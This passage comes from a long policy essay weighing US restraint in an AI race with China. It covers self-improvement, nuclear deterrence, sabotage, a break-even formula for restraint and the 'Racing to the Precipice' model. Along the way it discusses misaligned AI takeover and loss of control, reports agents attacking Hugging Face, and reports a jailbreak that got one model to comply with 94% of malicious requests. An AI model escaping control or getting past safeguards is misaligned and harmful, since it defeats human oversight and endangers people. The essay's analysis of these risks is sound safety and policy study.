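But AI may not be below the threshold. An average over 16 points hides any recent rise, and there are signs of one. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the return to research rises from 1 to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be above it. However, progress could slow if AI research runs short of chips for experiments or uses up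 the easy improvements.

Amodei's statement in September that AI had greatly sped up its own development doesn't settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how feedback from better AI interacts with the growing difficulty of further progress. In that model, AI can start to amplify its own progress before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can also be fast without self-amplification. Amodei could therefore be right that progress is fast but wrong that it is compounding, and a year without visible acceleration would not prove the sceptics right.

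If acceleration comes, it may be narrow at first. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to start in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, and to reach messier fields later. Most weapons development falls in those messier fields.

### From capability to weapons and wealth

New technologies usually spread slowly. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have risen by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies, more than by inventing them first. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the US became the leading industrial power, partly because it trained many ordinary engineers and used machine tools in many industries.

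In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly expect AI to spread only as fast as people and institutions can change. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners had to reorganise the buildings and the work around it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a seven-month lead in models would hardly affect national wealth, because few organisations change much in seven months.

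Anthropic replies that military capabilities "will not diffuse slowly". It says that when a new model is better than the last one at finding software flaws or coordinating drones, a government can use that ability "in weeks, not years". This argument is most convincing for hacking, which needs no factories. With the help of Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built the model first, the Communist Party could have used it to find flaws in American systems before anyone had fixed them.

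Militaries can be slow to adopt even software. Graylin says the US military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for its most sensitive work, and cites reports that it planned recent operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. If those reports are right, the military was further behind the American frontier than China's best models were. In that case, certifying models faster would strengthen the US military more than avoiding a month's delay for safety tests. Graylin adds that Chinese agencies face far fewer such delays, so China might get more military use from a lead of the same length.

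Amodei accepts that some companies will take years to adopt AI, but thinks this only delays its effects on business, because start-ups can replace the slow ones. Both sides may be right about different uses, since a hacking unit can start using a better model the day it arrives, while a hospital can't reorganise itself in a few weeks.

A lead that produced wealth would also have to last. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would, because AI ideas spread easily. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months later. Customers can also switch between AI models easily, whereas people stay on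 a social network because the people they know are there. Anthropic itself concedes that the competition has no point at which one side has won for good.

Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson contrast AI with stealth aircraft and extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which depend on huge investment and on manufacturing skills that nobody can learn from a paper. But the best AI chips are made with those lithography machines, so an American lead in models might disappear within months while the lead in compute lasted for many years.

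### Nuclear deterrence

Even if the leader turned better AI into wealth and better weapons, it might not be able to dictate to a nuclear power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the US has limited power to make Russia give way on what it cares about most. Disputes between nuclear powers depend less on who is stronger than on what Winter-Levy calls the "balance of nerves", meaning which side is willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. This holds as long as each side has a second strike, which is enough weapons to devastate an attacker even after being hit first.

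Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, describes three ways to take away a rival's second strike. An attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut the communications its leaders would use to order a launch, or build missile defences that stop any surviving missiles. AI might help with all three, for instance by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors to find submarines, or by hacking the systems used to communicate with them.

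Submarines would still be extremely hard to find because they are quiet, seawater blocks radar, and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they have collided with each other. An attacker would have to find every one at the same moment, because a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. A president would also have to trust the AI, and Lalwani doubts that one would accept without question the locations a system gave for all of China's nuclear weapons.

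*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the best case that a lead could be decisive. It argues that nuclear arsenals have been safe only because attacking them costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. But if AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, interceptors might cost $100,000 each, and building more would be worthwhile. By the mid-2030s, a country with a large AI lead could perhaps afford radar satellites that spot the wakes of submarines, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles with smaller warheads could also cut deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make a government more willing to order one.

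Pimpale's figures don't fully support this. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper, but the interceptor in the example becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor's price down to $1 million, the same as the missile's.

Even a tenfold cut looks difficult. Pimpale examines the accounts of two rocket companies, where production accounts for 31 to 51% of spending and research and administration account for the rest. If AI made research and administration free but didn't change production costs, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. Production costs would also have to fall by 70 to 80% to make the total ten times smaller. Pimpale argues that AI would lower them, because much of the price of components such as satellite star trackers comes from design and testing. That may be true of star trackers, but it is harder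 to believe of everything a rocket company builds.

The leader would also need years to build such a system, and its rival would see the satellites being launched. A seven-month lead is too short for that unless rapid self-improvement makes it the equivalent of many years. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* warns of that possibility, arguing that nuclear weapons protect a country without comparable AI only temporarily, because it won't be able to strengthen its second strike fast enough. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff "could really change the calculus".

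Amodei suggests ways to get around nuclear deterrence without a first strike on the weapons. AI might manipulate the people who operate them. A country might gain control of another through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. Or it might attack with drones and bet that nobody would start a nuclear war over them. This last option seems the most plausible, because nuclear threats have always been less believable against lesser attacks. Amodei doesn't claim that any of these would work, only that the stakes are too high to count on them failing. He also thinks nuclear-armed democracies should make their deterrents harder to attack.

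Pimpale and others mostly discuss whether the US could disarm its rivals, but the objection to American restraint depends on whether China could disarm the US, which would be harder. The US would still have all its submarines if it lost its lead in AI for a year. They can sail straight into the open ocean from either coast, while Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow gaps where the US Navy could often track them. Pimpale also says in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a decisive strategic advantage would require disabling every other state's arsenal at the same time, so China would have to disable those of Russia, Britain and France as well.

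### Sabotage between rivals

A country that feared losing its deterrent to a rival's AI might act before that happened. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If the threat of sabotage works, no lead becomes decisive. The threat would also give the US some protection if it slowed down and China pulled ahead, because the US could then threaten to sabotage China's project.

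Mateusz doubts that sabotage would be easy. The usual example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It took years to prepare and depended on detailed intelligence about the target, and gathering such intelligence is harder to automate than writing code. China has far more technical experts than Iran and would guard its best laboratory closely. Pimpale adds that sabotage has to come before the leader trains its most capable systems, and that physical attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start a war. Getting the timing right would be especially hard if AI can start to accelerate its own progress before outsiders notice.

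However, a saboteur could stop a lead from becoming decisive just by delaying the leading project by the length of the lead, and seven months is not much time to find corrupted training data and repeat a large training run. A small lead is therefore a poor basis for either country's safety.

### The nuclear monopoly and lost wars

West Point's Modern War Institute notes that officials and experts often compare the arrival of very powerful AI to that of nuclear weapons. The US was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The monopoly didn't allow Washington to dictate to Moscow. During those four years the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and blockaded West Berlin. Mateusz observes that the US didn't attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, though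 it was still well ahead.

The comparison is imperfect. The US had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948, and bombers would have had to carry them deep into Soviet territory, so it couldn't count on a quick victory. By contrast, a country can copy a finished AI model as many times as its chips allow. American restraint in the 1940s is also weak evidence of what China's leaders would do with a monopoly.

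Still, the monopoly shows that a leader has to act on a temporary advantage to make it permanent. According to Arbel and Tokson, the US could win an AI race permanently only by conquering China, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Graylin likewise thinks the advantage could disappear within weeks or months unless the US used it in a surprise attack. If China were ahead by a few months, it too would have to attack or threaten the US, which has nuclear submarines at sea, to gain permanent control.

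Mateusz cites the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as evidence that being much more powerful isn't enough to impose one's will. In Afghanistan and Iraq, though, the US overthrew the government within weeks and then failed to control what followed. Those two wars show that controlling a country is harder than conquering it, which is little reassurance to anyone who fears being conquered.

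Amodei replies that control has been hard because it takes so many people. Dictators need soldiers, police and informers, some of whom refuse the worst orders. AI could monitor a whole population and fly armed drones with very few people. If so, Iraq would be a bad guide to the future. But an occupier would first have to deploy cameras, drones and data centres across an entire country, and better models alone would not supply them.

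### How many AIs a country can run

The number of AIs a country can run may matter more than how many months ahead its best model is. Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" includes how many copies can run as well as how intelligent they are. He expects the chips used to train such a model could later run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Parrack argues that a ninefold advantage in compute would let the US put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China's AIs everywhere else.

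The model in Cunningham and colleagues allows a rough comparison between quantity and quality. They multiply the number of AI workers by a factor for how capable each one is. The studies they draw on imply that one extra point on Epoch's index is worth about 16 to 35% more workers. The 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 took something like a year and a half, so the frontier gains about a point a month. On these figures:

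| Advantage | Equivalent number of AI workers |
|---|---|
| One month's lead in models | 1.16 to 1.35 times as many |
| Seven months' lead in models | 3 to 8 times as many |
| Nine times the compute | 9 times as many |

A ninefold advantage in compute is worth as much as a lead of 7 to 15 months. If the US lost its whole lead in models, it would still have nine times as much AI labour as China. Even if its models fell seven months behind, it would still have at least slightly more.

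This is only a rough estimate. The exchange rate between quality and quantity combines two sets of results from different tasks and older models. The ninefold ratio covers all the compute in each country, much of which is used to serve customers. For some tasks, no number of weaker models is enough. Kimi K3 never broke into the Chrome browser in the British and American tests, and a thousand copies of it might have done no better.

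Faster progress would also make the quality of a country's models matter more relative to the number of AIs it can run. If AI began improving itself and the frontier gained five points a month, the ninefold advantage would be equivalent to a lead of only one and a half to three months.

China could also make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster, as Anthropic warns, though its supply of chips would still limit how many it could run. If Washington relaxed its export controls and the American advantage in compute fell to two to one, that advantage would amount to a lead of only two to five months at the present pace.

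## Whether Chinese leadership would be worse than the risks of racing

Premise 4 compares Chinese leadership with the racing risk that restraint would remove. Someone can therefore believe that a world led by China would be far worse than one led by the US and still favour American restraint. A high estimate of the danger from AI doesn't settle the comparison either. The comparison also depends on probabilities, because restraint would make Chinese leadership only somewhat more likely and catastrophe only somewhat less likely.

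### The break-even condition

The comparison needs four quantities:

- q is the fall in the probability that the US is ahead at the critical time.
- d is the probability that being ahead then is decisive.
- g is the value lost if China leads instead of the US, as a share of the value lost in a catastrophe.
- r is the fall in the probability of catastrophe that restraint brings.

Call the value lost in a catastrophe L. Restraint raises the chance that China is ahead by q. With probability d that lead is decisive, and the world then loses g × L. The expected cost of restraint is therefore q × d × g × L, and the expected benefit is r × L. The argument against restraint succeeds only if the cost is larger. L appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

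q × d × g > r

With q, d and g each at one half, for example, restraint would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 12.5 percentage points.

Premises 1 and 2 give q, since the US loses its place only if restraint shrinks the lead and China uses the gap. Premise 3 gives d, and premise 4 gives g and r. For the argument to hold, g has to be larger than r ÷ (q × d), which may be many times r, so g > r is not enough.

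The condition is an approximation, because it hardly matters who leads after a catastrophe that destroys civilisation. If C is the probability of such a catastrophe under restraint, and b is the probability that China would be ahead even without restraint, the fuller version is:

q × d × g × (1 − C) > r × (1 − b × d × g)

The left side shrinks because Chinese leadership does harm only if the world avoids catastrophe, and the right side shrinks because China would lead some of the worlds that restraint saves. If C is 10%, b is 20% and d × g is 25%, the left side falls by 10% and the right by 5%, so the simple version is close enough. If C is 50% instead, the left side halves, and the simple version makes the case against restraint look much stronger than it is.

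"Catastrophe" also has to mean the same thing throughout, because combining g from one definition with r from another gives a meaningless answer. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the word for anything that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. Lasting world dictatorship might well be worse than that, which would put g above 1. If catastrophe means human extinction, g is much lower, but r is lower too, because extinction is less likely.

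### What the condition leaves out

US restraint could make war less likely or more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that racing could push governments to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, leave each side unsure of the other's strength, and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Restraint would reduce those dangers, and r should include that reduction. But the paper also notes that states have started wars because they feared a rival was about to overtake them. A US that slowed down and saw China catch up might have the same fear, so r has to include the net effect of restraint on the risk of war.

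The condition also leaves out smaller harms. It treats a lead that isn't decisive as harmless, although China could use one to bully its neighbours, and it ignores the medical and economic benefits that slower AI progress would delay. Those omissions favour restraint, but the condition also favours racing by leaving out accidents that fall short of catastrophe. Amodei, for example, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

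A more serious omission is the chance that China, once ahead, would cause a catastrophe itself. Let a be the fall in risk that restraint brings when the identity of the leader doesn't change, and let c be the extra chance of catastrophe if China is ahead instead of the US. Then r = a − q × c, and the condition becomes:

q × (d × g + c) > a

Here d doesn't multiply c, because a careless leader could cause a disaster without a decisive advantage. So opponents of restraint who doubt that a lead would bring domination can still argue that China would be more dangerous in the lead, but they need evidence that it would be less careful than the US.

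### Repression and rule-setting

Defenders of the argument have good reasons to set g high. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the Chinese security services already combine facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring, and says that China's exports of such technology have helped other autocrats stifle dissent. Better AI would make this surveillance cheaper and more thorough.

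Amodei describes how far AI-enabled repression could go. An AI that could read all the world's electronic communications might list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so openly. Personal AI assistants that knew their users for years might persuade most of them to accept the regime. If one country also used AI to overpower the others, it could establish a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. Almost everyone would then lose their freedom for good, and g might be close to 1.

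Anthropic also argues that the countries where the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules and norms for using it. China shaping those norms is more likely than a world dictatorship, since a country can influence standards without conquering anyone, but it would do much less harm. Anthropic bases its case for a high g mainly on repression.

Game theorists call g "enmity". *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which each competitor has a level of enmity between 0 and 1. A competitor gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival wins safely. A competitor with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. In the model, competitors can improve their chances of winning by cutting safety, and the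 more they dread a rival's victory, the more reason they have to do it.

The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies that g is above 1. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who fear that officials reasoning this way about AI would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of it rather than fall behind.

### Reasons for a lower g

Only harms that depend on who leads belong in g. Amodei writes that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China, and that even in a balance of power each state could use AI to repress its own people. China could do this even if it were several months behind, so much of the suffering that defenders describe would also happen under American leadership. Amodei answers that a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. But that would take far more than being ahead, because the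 lead would have to be large enough to change how a nuclear power governs itself.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a criticism of Amodei, argues that authoritarian rule is an internal characteristic and doesn't make a country a threat to others. It bases this on Amodei's admission that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. Authoritarian rule doesn't by itself make a country a threat, but a government that faces no free elections or independent courts at home also has fewer obstacles to misusing power abroad. Amodei's fear also depends on China's AI capability, which most autocracies lack.

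American dominance would have its own dangers. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the US. Amodei partly agrees. He ranks democracies second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among those who might abuse powerful AI, and also lists AI companies. AI that would let a dictator replace reluctant soldiers and police could do the same for an elected government, and he says the safeguards against such abuse are already eroding in some democracies.

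This lowers g because g is the difference between the harm from Chinese dominance and the harm from American dominance. If Chinese dominance would destroy 60% as much value as a catastrophe, and American dominance, allowing for the chance of abuse, would destroy 20% as much, then g is 0.4. The American danger matters even if it is smaller than the Chinese one. Amodei's proposals to outlaw domestic mass surveillance and propaganda would widen the difference again.

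The size of g also depends heavily on how long the harm lasts:

g = share of value lost each year × share of the future for which the loss lasts

Suppose g is the loss from Chinese dominance as a fraction of the loss from extinction. If dominance destroyed half the value of each year for 50 years before it collapsed or reformed, g would be 0.5 for someone who cares only about those 50 years, and 0.025 for someone who cares equally about each of the next 1,000 years. If AI made the regime permanent, g would be 0.5 for both. Much of the disagreement about g is therefore about whether AI could make a dictatorship permanent and how much the distant future matters.

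Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say extinction could be substantially worse than a rival's decisive advantage, which would put g well below 1. They also distinguish whether racing serves a country's own interests from whether it is morally right. An American official who counts only American losses may reach a higher g than someone who counts everyone's, since people in other countries might lose less from Chinese leadership, and some in China might gain.

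### Whether China would take less care

Anthropic offers the most specific evidence that c is above zero. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Users can also remove whatever safeguards China's open models have.

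These figures show weaker protection against misuse. They are weaker evidence about loss of control, which depends on what an AI does without anyone asking. The best-known warning of that danger in 2026 came when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack doesn't show that American companies are more careless, because their more capable agents create more opportunities for such accidents, and the companies may also report more of them.

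Some of the difference may come from China's position in the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified AI race in which unsafe development was faster. Players who were behind tended to choose it more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. The game is very different from a laboratory with billions of dollars and government backing. But if the pattern holds, Chinese developers might become more careful once they were ahead, while American developers became less careful, and c would then be smaller than a comparison of their present habits suggests.

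People have argued about China's attitude to safety for years without much evidence. In a forum discussion that the user DMMF started, one participant suggested China might be a better steward of global safety than the US. Another replied that people in China couldn't hold the same discussion about their own government. A third, who had spent almost a decade in China, thought Beijing gave up nothing by supporting safe AI because it was too far behind to build anything dangerous. That argument has weakened as the gap has narrowed.

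Anthropic also has an argument that doesn't depend on China being careless. It expects a close race to push companies in both countries to release models sooner and with fewer precautions, and to make governments more reluctant to regulate. If restraint turned a comfortable American lead into a close race, it could create some of the risk it was meant to remove. Aschenbrenner likewise argues that the US could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right.

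Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the US would choose to use its lead for safety work, which would require slowing down. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

### How much risk restraint would remove

The physicist Max Tegmark has called the competition to build superhuman AI a "suicide race". If nobody can control such a system, it doesn't matter which country builds it, because neither country will be in charge afterwards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country can have a decisive advantage only while it controls its AI. Winning is therefore less valuable when loss of control is likely.

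American restraint might not remove much of the risk, because China could keep building and cause the same disaster later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race. They reply to this objection that no opponent is certain to race, and that holding back makes an opponent less likely to do so. That is reasonable to hope for in a negotiated slowdown, but Chinese developers have so far shown almost no sign of slowing down because American ones did. Tegmark's point therefore supports an agreement that stops both countries much better than it supports a halt by the US alone.

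How much a slower pace helps depends on whether safety research can catch up in the extra time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that each choose a speed from zero to full, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. The danger depends on how far the more capable company's AI is ahead of that knowledge.

Suppose safety advances at 60% of the speed capability does in a race, and keeps that pace if capability slows. Companies racing for 10 months would make 10 months of progress in capability and 6 in safety, leaving a gap of 4 months. If they slowed capability to 80% of full speed, they would take 12.5 months to reach the same level. Safety would have advanced by 7.5 months by then, leaving a gap of 2.5 months.

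The benefit of going slowly disappears if safety research can advance only when AI does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report this as one of the main arguments for racing. Researchers may need highly capable models to study, and may need those models to do some of the research. In the example, 10 months of capability progress would then always bring 6 months of safety progress, so going slowly would leave the gap at 4 months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, it halves the time available to learn from each generation of models. They also argue that laws, treaties and public debate take time however good the models are. The truth is probably in between, since researchers can learn more from a new model than from an old one but rarely learn all they can from either before the next arrives.

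Amodei takes this middle position. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He writes that today's models are different, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels could "greatly reduce the risk". This is the closest the head of a leading AI company has come to estimating r. He has access to unreleased models, but his judgement doesn't include a number, and he is describing a coordinated slowdown.

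The US might not be able to gain that much time by acting alone. In the *Cooperating against Catastrophe* model, the danger depends on whichever of the two companies is more capable, so slowing the leader helps only until the follower passes it. If China would need 6.5 to 13 months to reach the American frontier after a halt, stopping alone would gain the US roughly that long, which is at or below the bottom of Amodei's range. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone.

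Some other published figures look like estimates of r but aren't. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. That is about whether such AI will exist, not whether it will cause a catastrophe, and we couldn't work out from either probability how much restraint would help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give payoffs of 3 to each country if neither races, 1 to each if both do, and 0 to a country that holds back while the other races. They intend only the order of these payoffs to matter, so the payoffs can't be used to calculate r.

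In practice, people have to estimate r in two steps:

r = total risk of catastrophe × share of it that restraint removes

If someone puts the total risk at 10% and thinks a measure would remove a tenth of it, then r is one percentage point. Experts disagree widely about the total risk, and there is even less evidence about what share of it a measure would remove.

### Errors of comparison

An estimate of g should average over the good and bad outcomes on each side. A common mistake is to compare the best American outcome with the worst Chinese one. Anthropic describes two futures for 2028. In the first, democracies have a commanding lead, set the rules for AI and are well placed to work with China on safety. In the second, authoritarian governments shape the rules and the best models automate repression. These futures work well enough for Anthropic's purpose, which is to argue for tighter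 chip controls. But an argument against restraint based on them would leave out the possibility that an American lead ends in an accident or a seizure of power. Critics make the opposite mistake when they compare a cautious Communist Party with a reckless White House.

Another mistake is to count racing risk as zero. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" does this by ignoring the possibility that everyone loses the race. If r is zero, any loss of lead, however small, is a reason to reject restraint. Few people defend the assumption openly, but some come close to it by treating superintelligence as too speculative to plan for. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

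Only the risk that restraint would remove is relevant, but advocates of restraint often count the whole risk of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe: misaligned AI could take over, people could use obedient AI to seize power, a rival could start a preventive war, repeated disruptions could bring down society, or humans could gradually hand control to machines. A rule that made companies test for misaligned behaviour would mostly address the first. Most of these dangers could also return with later, more powerful systems, so a measure that prevented a catastrophe this year might only postpone it. A person who thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe can't use 20% in the condition unless the measure would remove the danger entirely.

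Opponents make the same mistake with q when they count the whole chance that China will lead. If China has a 20% chance of leading without American restraint and a 25% chance with it, q is 5 percentage points. The other 20 points are a reason to worry about China, but they don't result from restraint.

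## How the premises depend on one another

The break-even condition has separate terms for the size of the lead, the value of winning and the danger of racing, but these tend to rise and fall together. An AI powerful enough to let one country dominate another would also be more dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and rivals would have more reason to attack whoever was about to finish it. A higher estimate of the value of winning therefore strengthens the case against restraint, but it can also imply a higher estimate of the danger, which weakens that case.

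### Four claims behind the race

Mateusz divides the case for an American race into four theses:

1. AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
2. It would be good for the US to gain that advantage first.
3. The US can gain it in present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment.
4. Racing for it is the best bet even after rivals react.

Most public argument is about the fourth thesis. Critics say an American project would provoke a Chinese one, and supporters answer that China would race anyway. Both sides talk as if winning would bring control. If the third thesis is false, the race would raise tension and rush safety work, and winning would give the US much less than control. Mateusz expects either a stand-off like the Cold War or an American edge that helps in negotiations but doesn't let Washington dictate terms. The US would have only a short time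 to make that edge permanent, and it has been reluctant to strike first even against weaker opponents such as North Korea.

AI could be dangerous even if the third thesis is false. As Mateusz points out, an AI might be able to destabilise civilisation without reliably serving the country that built it. But someone who rejects the thesis because they expect AI to improve slowly has less reason to fear losing control of it, while someone who rejects it only because they think missile submarines would survive has as much reason as before.

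An opponent of restraint needs only the claim that China could come to dominate the US, not all four theses. That would probably be harder than the US coming to dominate China, so an opponent who rejects the third thesis would have to argue that China would be more willing to use its advantage. That claim is about intentions and needs its own evidence.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing by granting two assumptions that the case for racing needs. The first is that superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and put their own survival first. The paper argues that if both are true, racing brings three dangers.

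The first danger is war. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China would see an American project nearing completion as a threat to its existence. It would have to act before the system was finished, because by assumption nothing could deter the US afterwards. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres or chip factories and hope the war stayed limited.

Katzke and Futerman reject three ways the US might avoid a Chinese attack. If China didn't grasp what superintelligence meant, it wouldn't be racing, so the US would have no reason to race either. Keeping the project secret would be hard because it needs giant data centres. And if China thought it could win the race itself, the race would be so close that the US would have no time to spare for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem, because a China that couldn't steal the technology would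 have more reason to attack.

The second danger is loss of control, because a system that could defeat the world's armies could also defeat the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that only a sudden jump in ability is likely to give a decisive advantage, since rivals could match gradual progress or interrupt it. Such a jump would also give researchers the least time to check that their methods of control still worked.

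The third danger is that a race meant to protect democracy could end in a coup in the US. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled the system would have the same advantage over other Americans that the US had over China.

The argument about war doesn't depend on superintelligence being decisive. Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. American leaders who say that whoever wins AI wins everything could therefore increase the risk of war even if they are wrong.

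*The Manhattan Trap* is weaker on the case where China hasn't understood the stakes. The US might then want to finish before China understands them, and Beijing's reluctance to buy H200 chips suggests that it doesn't yet. Racing quietly against an unworried rival would be less likely to start a war, but the other two dangers would remain, and American politicians have talked openly about the race.

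The argument also applies only to a race for superintelligence, which Katzke and Futerman distinguish from keeping a general technological lead over China. Someone who wants better American AI for trade and ordinary defence can pursue it without falling into the trap, but can't claim that losing a few months would be fatal.

### If the rival races anyway

Supporters of racing often describe the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 to each side if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. A side that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0.

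Suppose the US thinks China will hold back with probability p. It can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%, which is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But if racing while China holds back were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would be better at any value of p. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the three dangers make winning alone worse than mutual restraint.

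Even in a trust dilemma, the best response to a rival who is certain to race is to race. *The Manhattan Trap* is therefore an argument for an agreement and gives little support to a halt by the US alone. Katzke and Futerman give an example that defenders of the objection could use, in which the US thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would build it.

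The example leaves out two of the paper's three dangers. If war or a coup had a 12% chance of spoiling an otherwise successful project, the total risk of building would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.88, or about 21%, slightly more than the risk of abstaining. It also matters how bad Chinese dominance would be. If it were half as bad as losing control, and China had the same 10% chance of losing control, the expected loss from abstaining would fall from 20% to 11%:

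0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.11

If China were certain to build, the same calculation would give 55%, and the US would do much better to build first if it could. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on how likely China is to race, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that China would be more likely to race because of an American race.

### Racing to the Precipice

The model of enmity described earlier comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

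The payoffs are 1 for a safe win, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's safe win, where e is enmity.

If everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the leader can work out how careful it can afford to be. Suppose it is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is less than s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, so the most safety the leader can choose is:

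s = Δ ÷ e (up to a maximum of 1)

A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 0.6 can choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. If it were 0.6 ahead, it could be completely safe and still win.

The table shows the chances of disaster calculated from the model's formulas. The first row is the basic race, with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, and each later row changes one thing about it.

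| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic race | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity halved to 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Capability counts for more (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The zeros show how simple the model is, and the percentages aren't forecasts. The direction in which each factor moves the risk is more useful. Disaster becomes less likely when capability matters more, because a team gains less by cutting corners. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

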